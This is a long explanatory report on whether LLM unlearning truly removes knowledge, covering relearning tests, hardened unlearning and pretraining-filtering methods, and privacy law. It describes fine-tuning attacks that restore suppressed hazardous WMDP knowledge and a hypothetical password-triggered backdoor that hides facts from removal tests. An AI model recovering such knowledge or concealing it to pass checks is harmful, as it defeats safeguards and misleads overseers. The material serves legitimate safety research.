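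Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They began with an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let θ be the original weights, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I( U(θ); Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

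Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the researchers estimated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five parts of 157 facts each. They used ordinary prose to make Llama 3 8B unlearn all five parts, then retrained it on four of them with multiple-choice questions and tested it on the fifth.

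Because the facts are independent, retraining on four of the parts can't teach the model the answers in the fifth. It teaches the model 628 answers and restores its tendency to answer questions of this kind. But if the fifth part includes the year the World Health Organization was founded, nothing in the other four bears on that fact. If the retrained model gets the year right more often than a guesser would, the year was still in its weights.

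Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Besides the event years, they used general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

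The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the original model scores 68% and the unlearned one returns to 60%, which is 88% of the original score. Subtracting the 25% guessing rate from both scores leaves 43 and 35 percentage points, so the model has kept about 81% of the knowledge.

The need to preserve other knowledge doesn't explain why the methods fell short. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event years so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep dropped to 25%, and retraining still restored much of what it was supposed to have forgotten.

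The researchers also checked that the retraining test works on a model they knew still contained the facts it seemed to have forgotten. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was still 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

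### The birthdays that did not come back

However, when Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays in the normal way and then used normal unlearning to remove them, retraining mostly failed to bring them back. After gradient ascent with a retain loss or training on wrong answers, accuracy stayed below 35% of the original model's, which is not far above guessing if the original was close to perfect. Only RMU still left most of the accuracy recoverable.

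This dataset also has a control that the others lack. The birthdays are invented, so an ordinary Llama model has never seen them. After the same retraining, such a model reached at most 31.2%, which shows that the facts are close to independent.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays. A reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different dates, and the result reversed once Deeb and Roger fixed this. In their accompanying post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they conclude that facts added by fine-tuning are probably an unreliable way to study unlearning, because they may be much easier to remove than facts from pretraining. They had only one dataset of this kind, so they couldn't say how serious the problem is.

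A reader of the post suggested instead that the model may store each random birthday in isolation because the birthdays have nothing in common. Retraining on some of them then wouldn't recover the rest. The reply was that the exact years of historical events seem nearly as isolated, yet the model did recover those. By this reasoning, the fine-tuning matters more than the randomness.

Either way, the result supports Ren and colleagues' doubts about TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning. It also makes the high attack success rates in the study by Gupta and colleagues more puzzling. Either the methods failed on what should have been an easy case, or the judge's scoring was too lenient.

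### Later replications

Other groups have since adopted the test. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses it, including its questions about birthdays, to evaluate a new unlearning method. Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran it on the newer Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The table gives their results for RMU, as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

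| Facts | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |

The results for cybersecurity and event years are close to the original finding. In biology, less of the lost accuracy came back, about 62%. RMU also did more general damage here than Deeb and Roger allowed. It cut the biology model's score on a broad exam from 65.1% to 45.5%, so some of the missing accuracy may be due to this damage rather than forgetting.

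Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why training on some facts restores others. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along all the rest. The few strong directions are shared by many texts. Unlearning mostly moves the activations along these shared directions, so a correction learned from one set of facts also corrects the others. In a simplified linear analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

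1 − exp( −c σ² T )

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a strong direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes 3%. In their measurements, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest directions.

This fits the results of the Anthropic audit, in which a single common shift accounted for much of the apparent forgetting in some unlearned models. It also shows how a model could pass the test without forgetting anything. Deeb and Roger say that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Xiao and colleagues built methods to avoid the shared directions, and the best of them held accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 31.6% after retraining.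 That method may have removed the knowledge, or it may have suppressed it in a way this test doesn't undo.

The accompanying post describes a hypothetical extreme case in which a developer trains a model to recall hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and somehow makes this behavior robust to further training. The facts would still be in the weights, but the test would indicate that they were gone.

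The opposite worry is that the test is too strict. Another reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* imagined perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model. This might leave a gap so distinctive that a little related training would restore the missing knowledge. The reply was that an attacker could use the gap too. The knowledge also wouldn't count as removed by definition, because if it can be inferred from the gap, the weights still contain it. But a model might also reconstruct parts of a novel's plot from the retraining text and general knowledge of stories, which is why the test needs facts like birthdays and dates.

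### Recalling an algorithm or reinventing it

A model may be able to work out most kinds of knowledge from other things it knows, though not an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday. If it can derive a formula it has lost, recovering the formula doesn't show that any trace of it remained.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could have invented classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes. Every available model has already been trained on text about these algorithms, so the team first used unlearning to block the memory.

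They trained three models to forget 20 algorithms, with a separate run for each model and algorithm. Their unlearning method follows RULE and PURGE. It begins with a warm start on refusals, followed by GRPO with a reward of 1 if a judge model rates the answer as readable and revealing nothing about the target algorithm, and 0 otherwise. A retain loss protects general ability. Afterwards, between 90% and 96% of the models' answers to questions about the target algorithm revealed nothing about it, on average.

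Each model then got a programming problem that could only be solved within the time limit by using the missing algorithm or another equally fast one. The model could run code, and after a failed submission it received feedback from a copy of itself. There were 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Unlearned model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
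|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length before answering (the first and third in the table) solved almost all of them.

The results in the last column are little evidence of whether a model remembers the algorithm. A step-by-step hint describes the algorithm in plain language, so the model only needs to be able to turn that description into code. With these hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better after unlearning than before.

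A success in the first column may mean that the algorithm was still in the weights or that the model worked it out from scratch. Dijkstra's algorithm looks like a case of leftover knowledge. It was the least forgotten of the 20 algorithms in every model, and about a quarter of the answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma still revealed some knowledge of it. These two models then solved the problem in 55.5% and 88.3% of attempts, respectively.

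Qwen3-4B-Thinking seems more likely to have worked out Kadane's algorithm afresh, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The model revealed nothing about the algorithm when questioned but wrote a working solution in 96.1% of attempts, and the idea is simple enough for a good programmer to work out. Leftover knowledge is still hard to rule out, because the team trained the models only on questions about the concept and deliberately left out programming tasks. A model may therefore have learned to refuse the questions while still knowing how to write the code.

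The models recovered simple algorithms much more often than difficult ones, but this doesn't show whether they derived the algorithms or remembered them. Simple algorithms are easier to derive, and they probably also appear more often in textbooks and code, so the models would have memorised them more thoroughly.

The failures are also ambiguous, because the nine unrecovered algorithms don't prove that GRPO removed anything. In another experiment, the team left the weights of four models unchanged and only blocked the words of the algorithm's name while the model was writing. The recovery rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. All the knowledge was still in the weights, but it was harder to retrieve without the name. Recovery also depends on how much support the model gets. With the same weights, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average recovery rate was 30.1% with feedback on failed attempts,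 20.5% without it, and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning doesn't guarantee removal. They treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because leftover knowledge could only help. The name-blocking result weakens this argument a little, since suppression can apparently also interfere with reasoning that would otherwise have worked. To separate the two readings properly, someone would have to train a model on text without the algorithm and give it the same problems.

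A model can sometimes deduce an ordinary fact it has forgotten from related facts it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships. For example, a model that has forgotten who someone's uncle is can often infer it from facts about parents and siblings. Making one such fact impossible to deduce could require the model to forget more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods tested largely prevented these deductions while keeping the model useful.

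Whether a derived answer counts as a failure depends on the goal. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* judges unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, which may still give an answer that the retained data support, so a derived answer is not necessarily a failure by that standard. If the goal is to keep a dangerous method out of circulation, a derived answer is as much a failure as a remembered one.

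### What is missing for RULE and PURGE

No independent team appears to have published a recovery test on models trained with RULE or PURGE. The evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which used adversarial questions.

In the RWKU results, RULE does much worse on those than on plain questions. Zhang and colleagues saw similar gaps with the two other reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, so the weakness isn't specific to GRPO.

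Zaradoukas and colleagues call PURGE robust because it lowered the score on eight of the nine types of adversarial prompt in RWKU. But in their table, PURGE averaged 0.481 on these prompts, and an unlearning method that uses only the prompt and changes no weights averaged 0.484. The prompt-only method can't have removed any knowledge, yet it did almost as well, so this score can't be evidence of removal.

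The algorithm study comes closest to filling the gap because its method combines elements of both. But it tested whether models could solve problems and didn't retrain them on related material to see what knowledge they recovered.

Such a test should be feasible, because Zaradoukas and colleagues have published their trained models. However, RWKU's questions about one person overlap, so retraining a model on half of what it knew about Stephen King would also teach it much of the other half. Deeb and Roger's event years would work better. A developer could use GRPO to reward a model for never stating the years, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. There is a good chance that the model would recover most of the remaining years, because the reward stops changing the weights once the model no longer states them, but nobody seems to have checked.

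## Training methods that aim at lasting removal

A little further training restores much of what ordinary unlearning seems to remove, so several teams have designed methods to withstand it. Some methods fine-tune a finished model to forget in a way that is harder to reverse. Others copy the model's behaviour into newly initialised weights, or intervene during pretraining, before the model has learned the material.

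### Making small weight changes harmless

An attacker who retrains a model adds some change δ to its weights θ. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) adapted to unlearning, prepares for this by replacing the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

SAM forget loss = largest forget loss(θ + δ) over all δ no longer than ρ

Ordinary training can settle at a point where the forget loss is low but rises as soon as the weights move. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains toward a flatter region, where the loss stays low for weight changes within a radius ρ that the developer chooses. An attacker then has to move the weights further to bring the answers back.

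But an attacker can change the weights by more than ρ. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) retrained SAM-hardened models on the forgotten material and found that stronger attacks weakened the protection considerably.

The optimiser, the rule that turns a loss into weight changes, also affects how well unlearning lasts. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, compared Adam, the usual choice, with cruder alternatives. The crudest, zeroth-order optimisation, never calculates a gradient. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

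estimated gradient = u × [ f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu) ] / 2μ

Here f is the training loss and μ is the size of the shift. The optimiser averages the estimate over several random directions. On average, the result is the gradient of the mean of f over nearby weights. Zeroth-order optimisation therefore guards against typical small changes to the weights, rather than the worst one as SAM does.

On the Harry Potter novels in MUSE, the model unlearned with zeroth-order steps revealed the least after 100 steps of retraining on forgotten text. But it had forgotten less before retraining and lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. To combine the strengths of both optimizers, Lang and colleagues alternate blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps. Using this hybrid with NPO to make a model forget 20 TOFU authors left its utility at 61.5, compared with 63.2 before unlearning and 53.2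 with Adam alone.

The hybrid also resisted retraining on WMDP's biology topics better than SAM did. But the attacker had only 40 forget samples, and pure zeroth-order training resisted longer retraining better than the hybrid. Resistance to so little retraining is evidence about the shape of the loss near the current weights. A model could pass this test and still retain knowledge that a slightly larger change to the weights would recover.

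### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, runs attacks during training. It starts from a model that has already undergone some form of unlearning. In each of 750 rounds, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures the loss on that copy. The total it minimises is

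total loss = λ × tamper loss(θ after the attack) + retain loss(θ)

Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of tamper loss was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertain (high-entropy) predictions instead eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

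They then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and general accuracy before the attacks.

| Topic | Original model | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | General accuracy, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
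| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Attacks almost eliminated RMU's effect and left most of TAR's intact, but TAR lowered the model's general accuracy by about 11 percentage points. TAR was also less resistant to attacks that train only a small number of weights, and to attacks at some learning rates not covered in its training.

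Later evidence on TAR is less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its comparison because it is resource-intensive and delicate, and cites two other teams that found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing noticeably less fluent. In Shone and Dunlap's audit, the right answer still seemed to form inside the TAR model before later layers suppressed it. TAR may therefore make suppression harder to undo without removing much knowledge.

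### Updating only what is specific to the fact

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that unlearning fails because it mostly breaks general representations that the target knowledge shares with harmless knowledge. Even text about other facts activates those representations, so an attacker who retrains the model on it repairs them and restores the target knowledge. Xiao and colleagues' analysis of shared directions is consistent with this explanation.

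Sondej and Yang use the example that Paris is France's capital. Training can stop a model from giving this answer without removing the fact, for instance by damaging its ability to process the word "capital". They compared the weight updates for different facts and estimated that unlearning the Paris fact would also unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. For less closely related facts, the figure was around 8%.

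The overlap arises because the activations for related facts share components. The update to a weight matrix is computed from the activation a that enters the matrix and the gradient g that comes back from the loss. As in linear regression, its effect on another input a′ is proportional to a·a′. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 0) for France and (3, 0, 1) for Spain, where the first number represents "capital of a country". An update computed for France then has a relative effect of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 on France and 3 × 3 = 9 on Spain. Deleting the first number before computing the update reduces these effects to 1 and 0. The step must then be larger to have the same effect on France, but it no longer affects Spain.

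CIR does this with real activations. It finds the directions along which activations vary most across the forget set (their principal components) and removes the average and the top 24 directions from each activation. It treats the gradients similarly, removing 36 directions, and then computes the update. Its loss pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions, using Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. They stopped CIR once it had raised the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods an increase of 3%. After the retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best competitor in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. CIR took less than three GPU-seconds per fact.

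The factor of 80 is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points. The competing method's lasting drop was therefore at most 1.25 points, and almost any real effect would be a large multiple of that. Sondej and Yang's comparison of 50 unlearning runs is more interesting. Forgetting achieved before the model's general loss rose by 0.1% survived the attack, while forgetting achieved afterwards was usually reversible.

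Deeb and Roger's test is less conclusive for CIR. CIR deliberately avoids changes that different facts have in common and, like Xiao and colleagues' methods, might hide each fact separately. Retraining the model on the target facts themselves, and comparing it with a model that never knew them, would help show whether the knowledge is gone.

A developer might have to unlearn each fact in several languages. In the same comparison of updates, unlearning the English sentence about Paris carried over to German at 54% but to Russian at only 16%.

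### Why copying behaviour leaves knowledge in place

Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to answer exactly as if it had never seen the forbidden material is enough to remove that knowledge lastingly. They pretrained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's word probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

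When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar when the forbidden skill was multiplication and division. Most recovery tests lack the control used here, a model that never learned the material.

The loss explains the result. Training one model to match another minimises the divergence between their word probabilities, and the gradient on each word's score is

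student's probability − teacher's probability

Once the probabilities match, this difference is zero for every word and the weights stop changing. GRPO also stops updating the weights when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. The bilingual model only needs to change enough to stop its knowledge of Korean from reaching the output, and any knowledge that remains in earlier layers adds nothing to the loss. The randomly initialised model starts without this knowledge and can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey.

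### Suppress first, then distil

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that it can turn suppression into something closer to removal. Developers normally don't have the oracle, so they replaced it with a teacher that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The student had the same design but started from random weights. The teacher still held the unwanted knowledge, but most of it didn't transfer to the student. The student resisted relearning much better than the teacher did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

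Alignment training could therefore contribute to removal, because preference losses and reinforcement learning act on a model's outputs, and in this method the teacher only has to provide clean outputs. Lee and colleagues tested gradient difference, an entropy-based method and RMU, but not refusal tuning or reinforcement learning.

A refusal-trained model might make a poor teacher because distillation uses ordinary documents, and a model that refuses the question "Where was Hina Ameen born?" may still predict "Karachi" in the middle of a biography. The student would then learn the fact. Even a teacher that answers "Lahore" instead can pass the fact on if "Karachi" remains its second choice, because the student copies all of the teacher's probabilities. A suppression method used before distillation therefore has to work on running text as well as questions, and do more than push the right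 answer into second place.

The experiments give some support to this. In arithmetic, the teacher model produced by the entropy-based method had 1.3% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 80% on the permitted ones, while the RMU teacher had 6.8% and 62%. The RMU teacher's student was also less robust.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

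damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

The model is unchanged at α = 0 and starts from random weights at α = β = 1. Most comparisons used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. A larger α slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

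These results come from small models in which the forbidden material was a whole language or half of arithmetic. To test UNDO on the hazardous questions of WMDP, Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, by a quarter. UNDO again slowed relearning, but general exam scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods struck a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little to repair the damage, on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would be able to suppress the material first at little extra cost.

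### Leaving the material out

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version they then ran some of those documents through a small classifier. The filtering used less than 1% of the total compute. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach at Anthropic for several kinds of weapons, and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline.

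Before any attack, circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal state on a hazardous topic, suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly better than filtering did, as measured by multiple-choice questions. But the filtered models held up better under attack. They showed substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the fine-tuned safeguards withstood. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

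The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The passage supplies the knowledge, so this isn't evidence against removal, but it matters for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues also note that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so they expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the compute to run more steps.

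Filtering depends on recognising the unwanted text. The classifier in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Developers who raise the flagging threshold to keep more useful text also let more hazardous text through.

### Giving knowledge a removable place

*Gradient routing*, a technique from 2024, lets developers train on the flagged text while controlling which parts of the network learn from it. After training, they delete the part that holds the unwanted knowledge.

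Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In one experiment they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The treatment of each text depended on its label:

| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
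| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except biology weights | All except biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

When a model is trained with the biology weights switched off, the rest of the model learns to work without them. The developer sets those weights to zero at the end of training.

An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to bring the SGTM-trained model's knowledge of biology back to normal, the same number as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After unlearning with RMU, it took only 50 steps. SGTM also made the model learn general knowledge more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less compute.

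The method also worked well when some of the data was unlabelled. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model had only as much knowledge of Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would produce, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, the model relies on them for unlabelled Spanish too, so those weights receive most of the learning. This effect is called absorption. Leakage into the other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

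GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends the idea to several subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small group of neurons, or module, to every feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is then

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where E₁ might be the virology module, and m₁ is 1 to switch it on and 0 to switch it off. Virology text always updates the virology module and sometimes also the core, with a probability that the developer chooses. A lower probability isolates the subject better, but the model learns it less well.

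The main GRAM experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removed the subject about as effectively as filtering out its data, and one training run gave 16 possible combinations of subjects. A simpler method, which pretrains without the sensitive text and then learns each subject in a small set of add-on weights, did nearly as well. But GRAM removed more when half the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of the normal training run needed to predict a subject equally well, so a lower score means more was removed. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and the add-on weights both scored 0.85. The missing labels in that test were random, whereas real labelling errors may be concentrated in the documents that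 are hardest to recognise.

GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens for each subject, while O'Brien and colleagues' attacker had 600 times as many. The relative gap between a model with the module and one without it widened with model size up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size tested, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models still know more about a removed subject in absolute terms. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

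### A map drawn in advance

With SGTM and GRAM, developers choose which weights will hold virology before training begins, so they don't have to search the finished model for them. Boglioni and colleagues used the same principle when they assigned fictional people to known weights.

Modules exist only for subjects that someone flagged before pretraining. The model learns every other subject in the shared weights, along with everything else, so there is no module to switch off. Absorption doesn't solve this problem. It can draw an unlabelled virology paper into the virology module because thousands of labelled papers have already made that module useful for virology. There is no such module for a stranger's address. If the address appears in a virology paper, part of it may end up in the virology module by accident.

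Dividing knowledge more finely might help. Roland and colleagues describe a parallel method by Ghosal and others that assigns individual facts, rather than broad subjects, to removable weights. Someone still has to list the facts before training, and knowledge can be too entangled to separate, as when the same biology underlies both a vaccine and a weapon.

### One person's request

Suppose Hina Ameen were a real, little-known author who asked a developer to delete her birthplace, home address and phone number from a finished model. These details appear on a dozen web pages in the training text.

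| Method | What the developer needs | Compute for this request | Strongest relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | A few sentences stating each fact | Seconds | Retraining on other facts in the same field |
| Suppression and distillation | The same, plus a large amount of ordinary text | 60–80% of retraining, in small models | 500 steps on the forgotten material |
| Filtering | A list of the pages | A new pretraining run | 10,000 steps on the removed subject |
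| SGTM or GRAM | Labels on the pages before pretraining | Almost none | About as robust as filtering, under shorter attacks |

Among the hardened forms of fine-tuning, TAR is unsuitable because it lowers general accuracy by 11 points, which no developer would accept to remove one person's details. CIR looks much better but would need some adjustment. It treats whatever the forget set has in common as irrelevant, and it normally finds these common directions in the forget set itself. If every sentence there is about Ameen, the directions may include the ones that represent her, and CIR would then protect what it was supposed to change. The developer could instead calculate the directions from sentences about many different people, though nobody appears to have tested this.

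Distillation makes sense only for many removal requests at once. A developer could collect a year's worth of requests, suppress all the details in the current model, and distil it into the next one. Lee and colleagues showed that a student model can fail to learn a language that made up half of its teacher's training text. This may not hold for a phone number that appeared a dozen times, since it depends on how completely the teacher stops predicting the number in running text.

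Filtering the training data would be the most reliable choice for the developer's next model, but it would not change the model already in use. Pages about a person are easy to find if the name is unusual, but searching for a common name would also bring up pages about other people.

SGTM or GRAM could delete the details almost instantly, but only if the developer had foreseen the request. A module for all personal contact details would be easier to plan, but switching it off would remove everyone's details along with Ameen's. A separate module for each person isn't realistic at the size Roland and colleagues used, 49 million parameters per module. So for a model already in use, the developer would need something like CIR, whose published results are based on 277 questions about biology and cybersecurity, none about a private person.

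## When suppression is enough: privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

Hina Ameen's developer could try to remove her details from the weights or just stop the model from repeating them. Which would satisfy her depends on why she asked. A reliable refusal is enough if she wants strangers to stop getting her home address from a chatbot, but not if she objects to the company having trained on her data at all. Copyright owners and people worried about weapons have other complaints, and each may call for a different standard of forgetting, whether suppression, removal or equivalence to a retrained model.

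### Two goals that come apart

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that achieving removal doesn't guarantee suppression, or the reverse. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal, and a model can still produce something its developers left out. For example, the developers of the image generator CommonCanvas used only pictures with Creative Commons licences, but some were personal photographs that happened to show Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey on request.

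This is a strong argument against a developer who runs NPO on a model and then claims to have complied with a deletion law, but a weaker one against suppression itself. Bogen and colleagues answer much of it in the same paper. They think suppression is often what the interested parties want, and they expect judges and regulators to look at whether a developer took reasonable steps, even if the results are imperfect.

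Search engines offer a precedent for chatbots that decline to give someone's address. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain links from people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" those users from reaching the links.

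Making a model forget more thoroughly than the purpose requires also has a drawback, because stronger forgetting usually removes related knowledge too. In an October 2026 lecture, summarised in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal warned that unlearning can also change other model behaviour, including aspects of safety.

Suppression is enough when the harm comes from what the model says, unless the person looking for the knowledge has a copy of the weights. It doesn't resolve a complaint about the weights themselves.

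### Privacy: when a model holds personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The right applies in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully, and has exceptions, including for legal obligations and some research. Unlearning researchers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still an open question.

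Much depends on whether a model's weights contain personal data. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that coordinates national privacy regulators, adopted in December 2024. It says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

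- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, deliberately or not, is insignificant.

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

This standard is stricter than suppression but less strict than full removal. It covers the weights as well as the answers, but excludes far-fetched attacks. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting direct extraction. Refusal training would often be such a measure. If a developer publishes the weights and brief retraining can recover the details, it would be hard to argue that the model is anonymous.

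A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using it and has to deal with people's requests about their data. If the developer broke the law in training the model, regulators can impose any proportionate measure, from a fine to erasure of the whole model. Suppression can count in the developer's favour even if it doesn't make the model anonymous, because the EDPB lists training techniques that try to "remove or suppress personal data" among the safeguards that can help justify using a model.

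The French regulator, CNIL, also considers cost. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" to requests concerning a model. According to PPC Land, a news site, CNIL suggests retraining periodically so that one run can satisfy many requests. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it expects robust output filters or similar measures, and it favors general rules against producing personal data over simple blocklists.

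European enforcement has done little to settle the question. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### What Canada's regulators accepted

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a more detailed decision on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Canadian privacy laws give no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw consent, and companies may keep personal information only as long as they need it.

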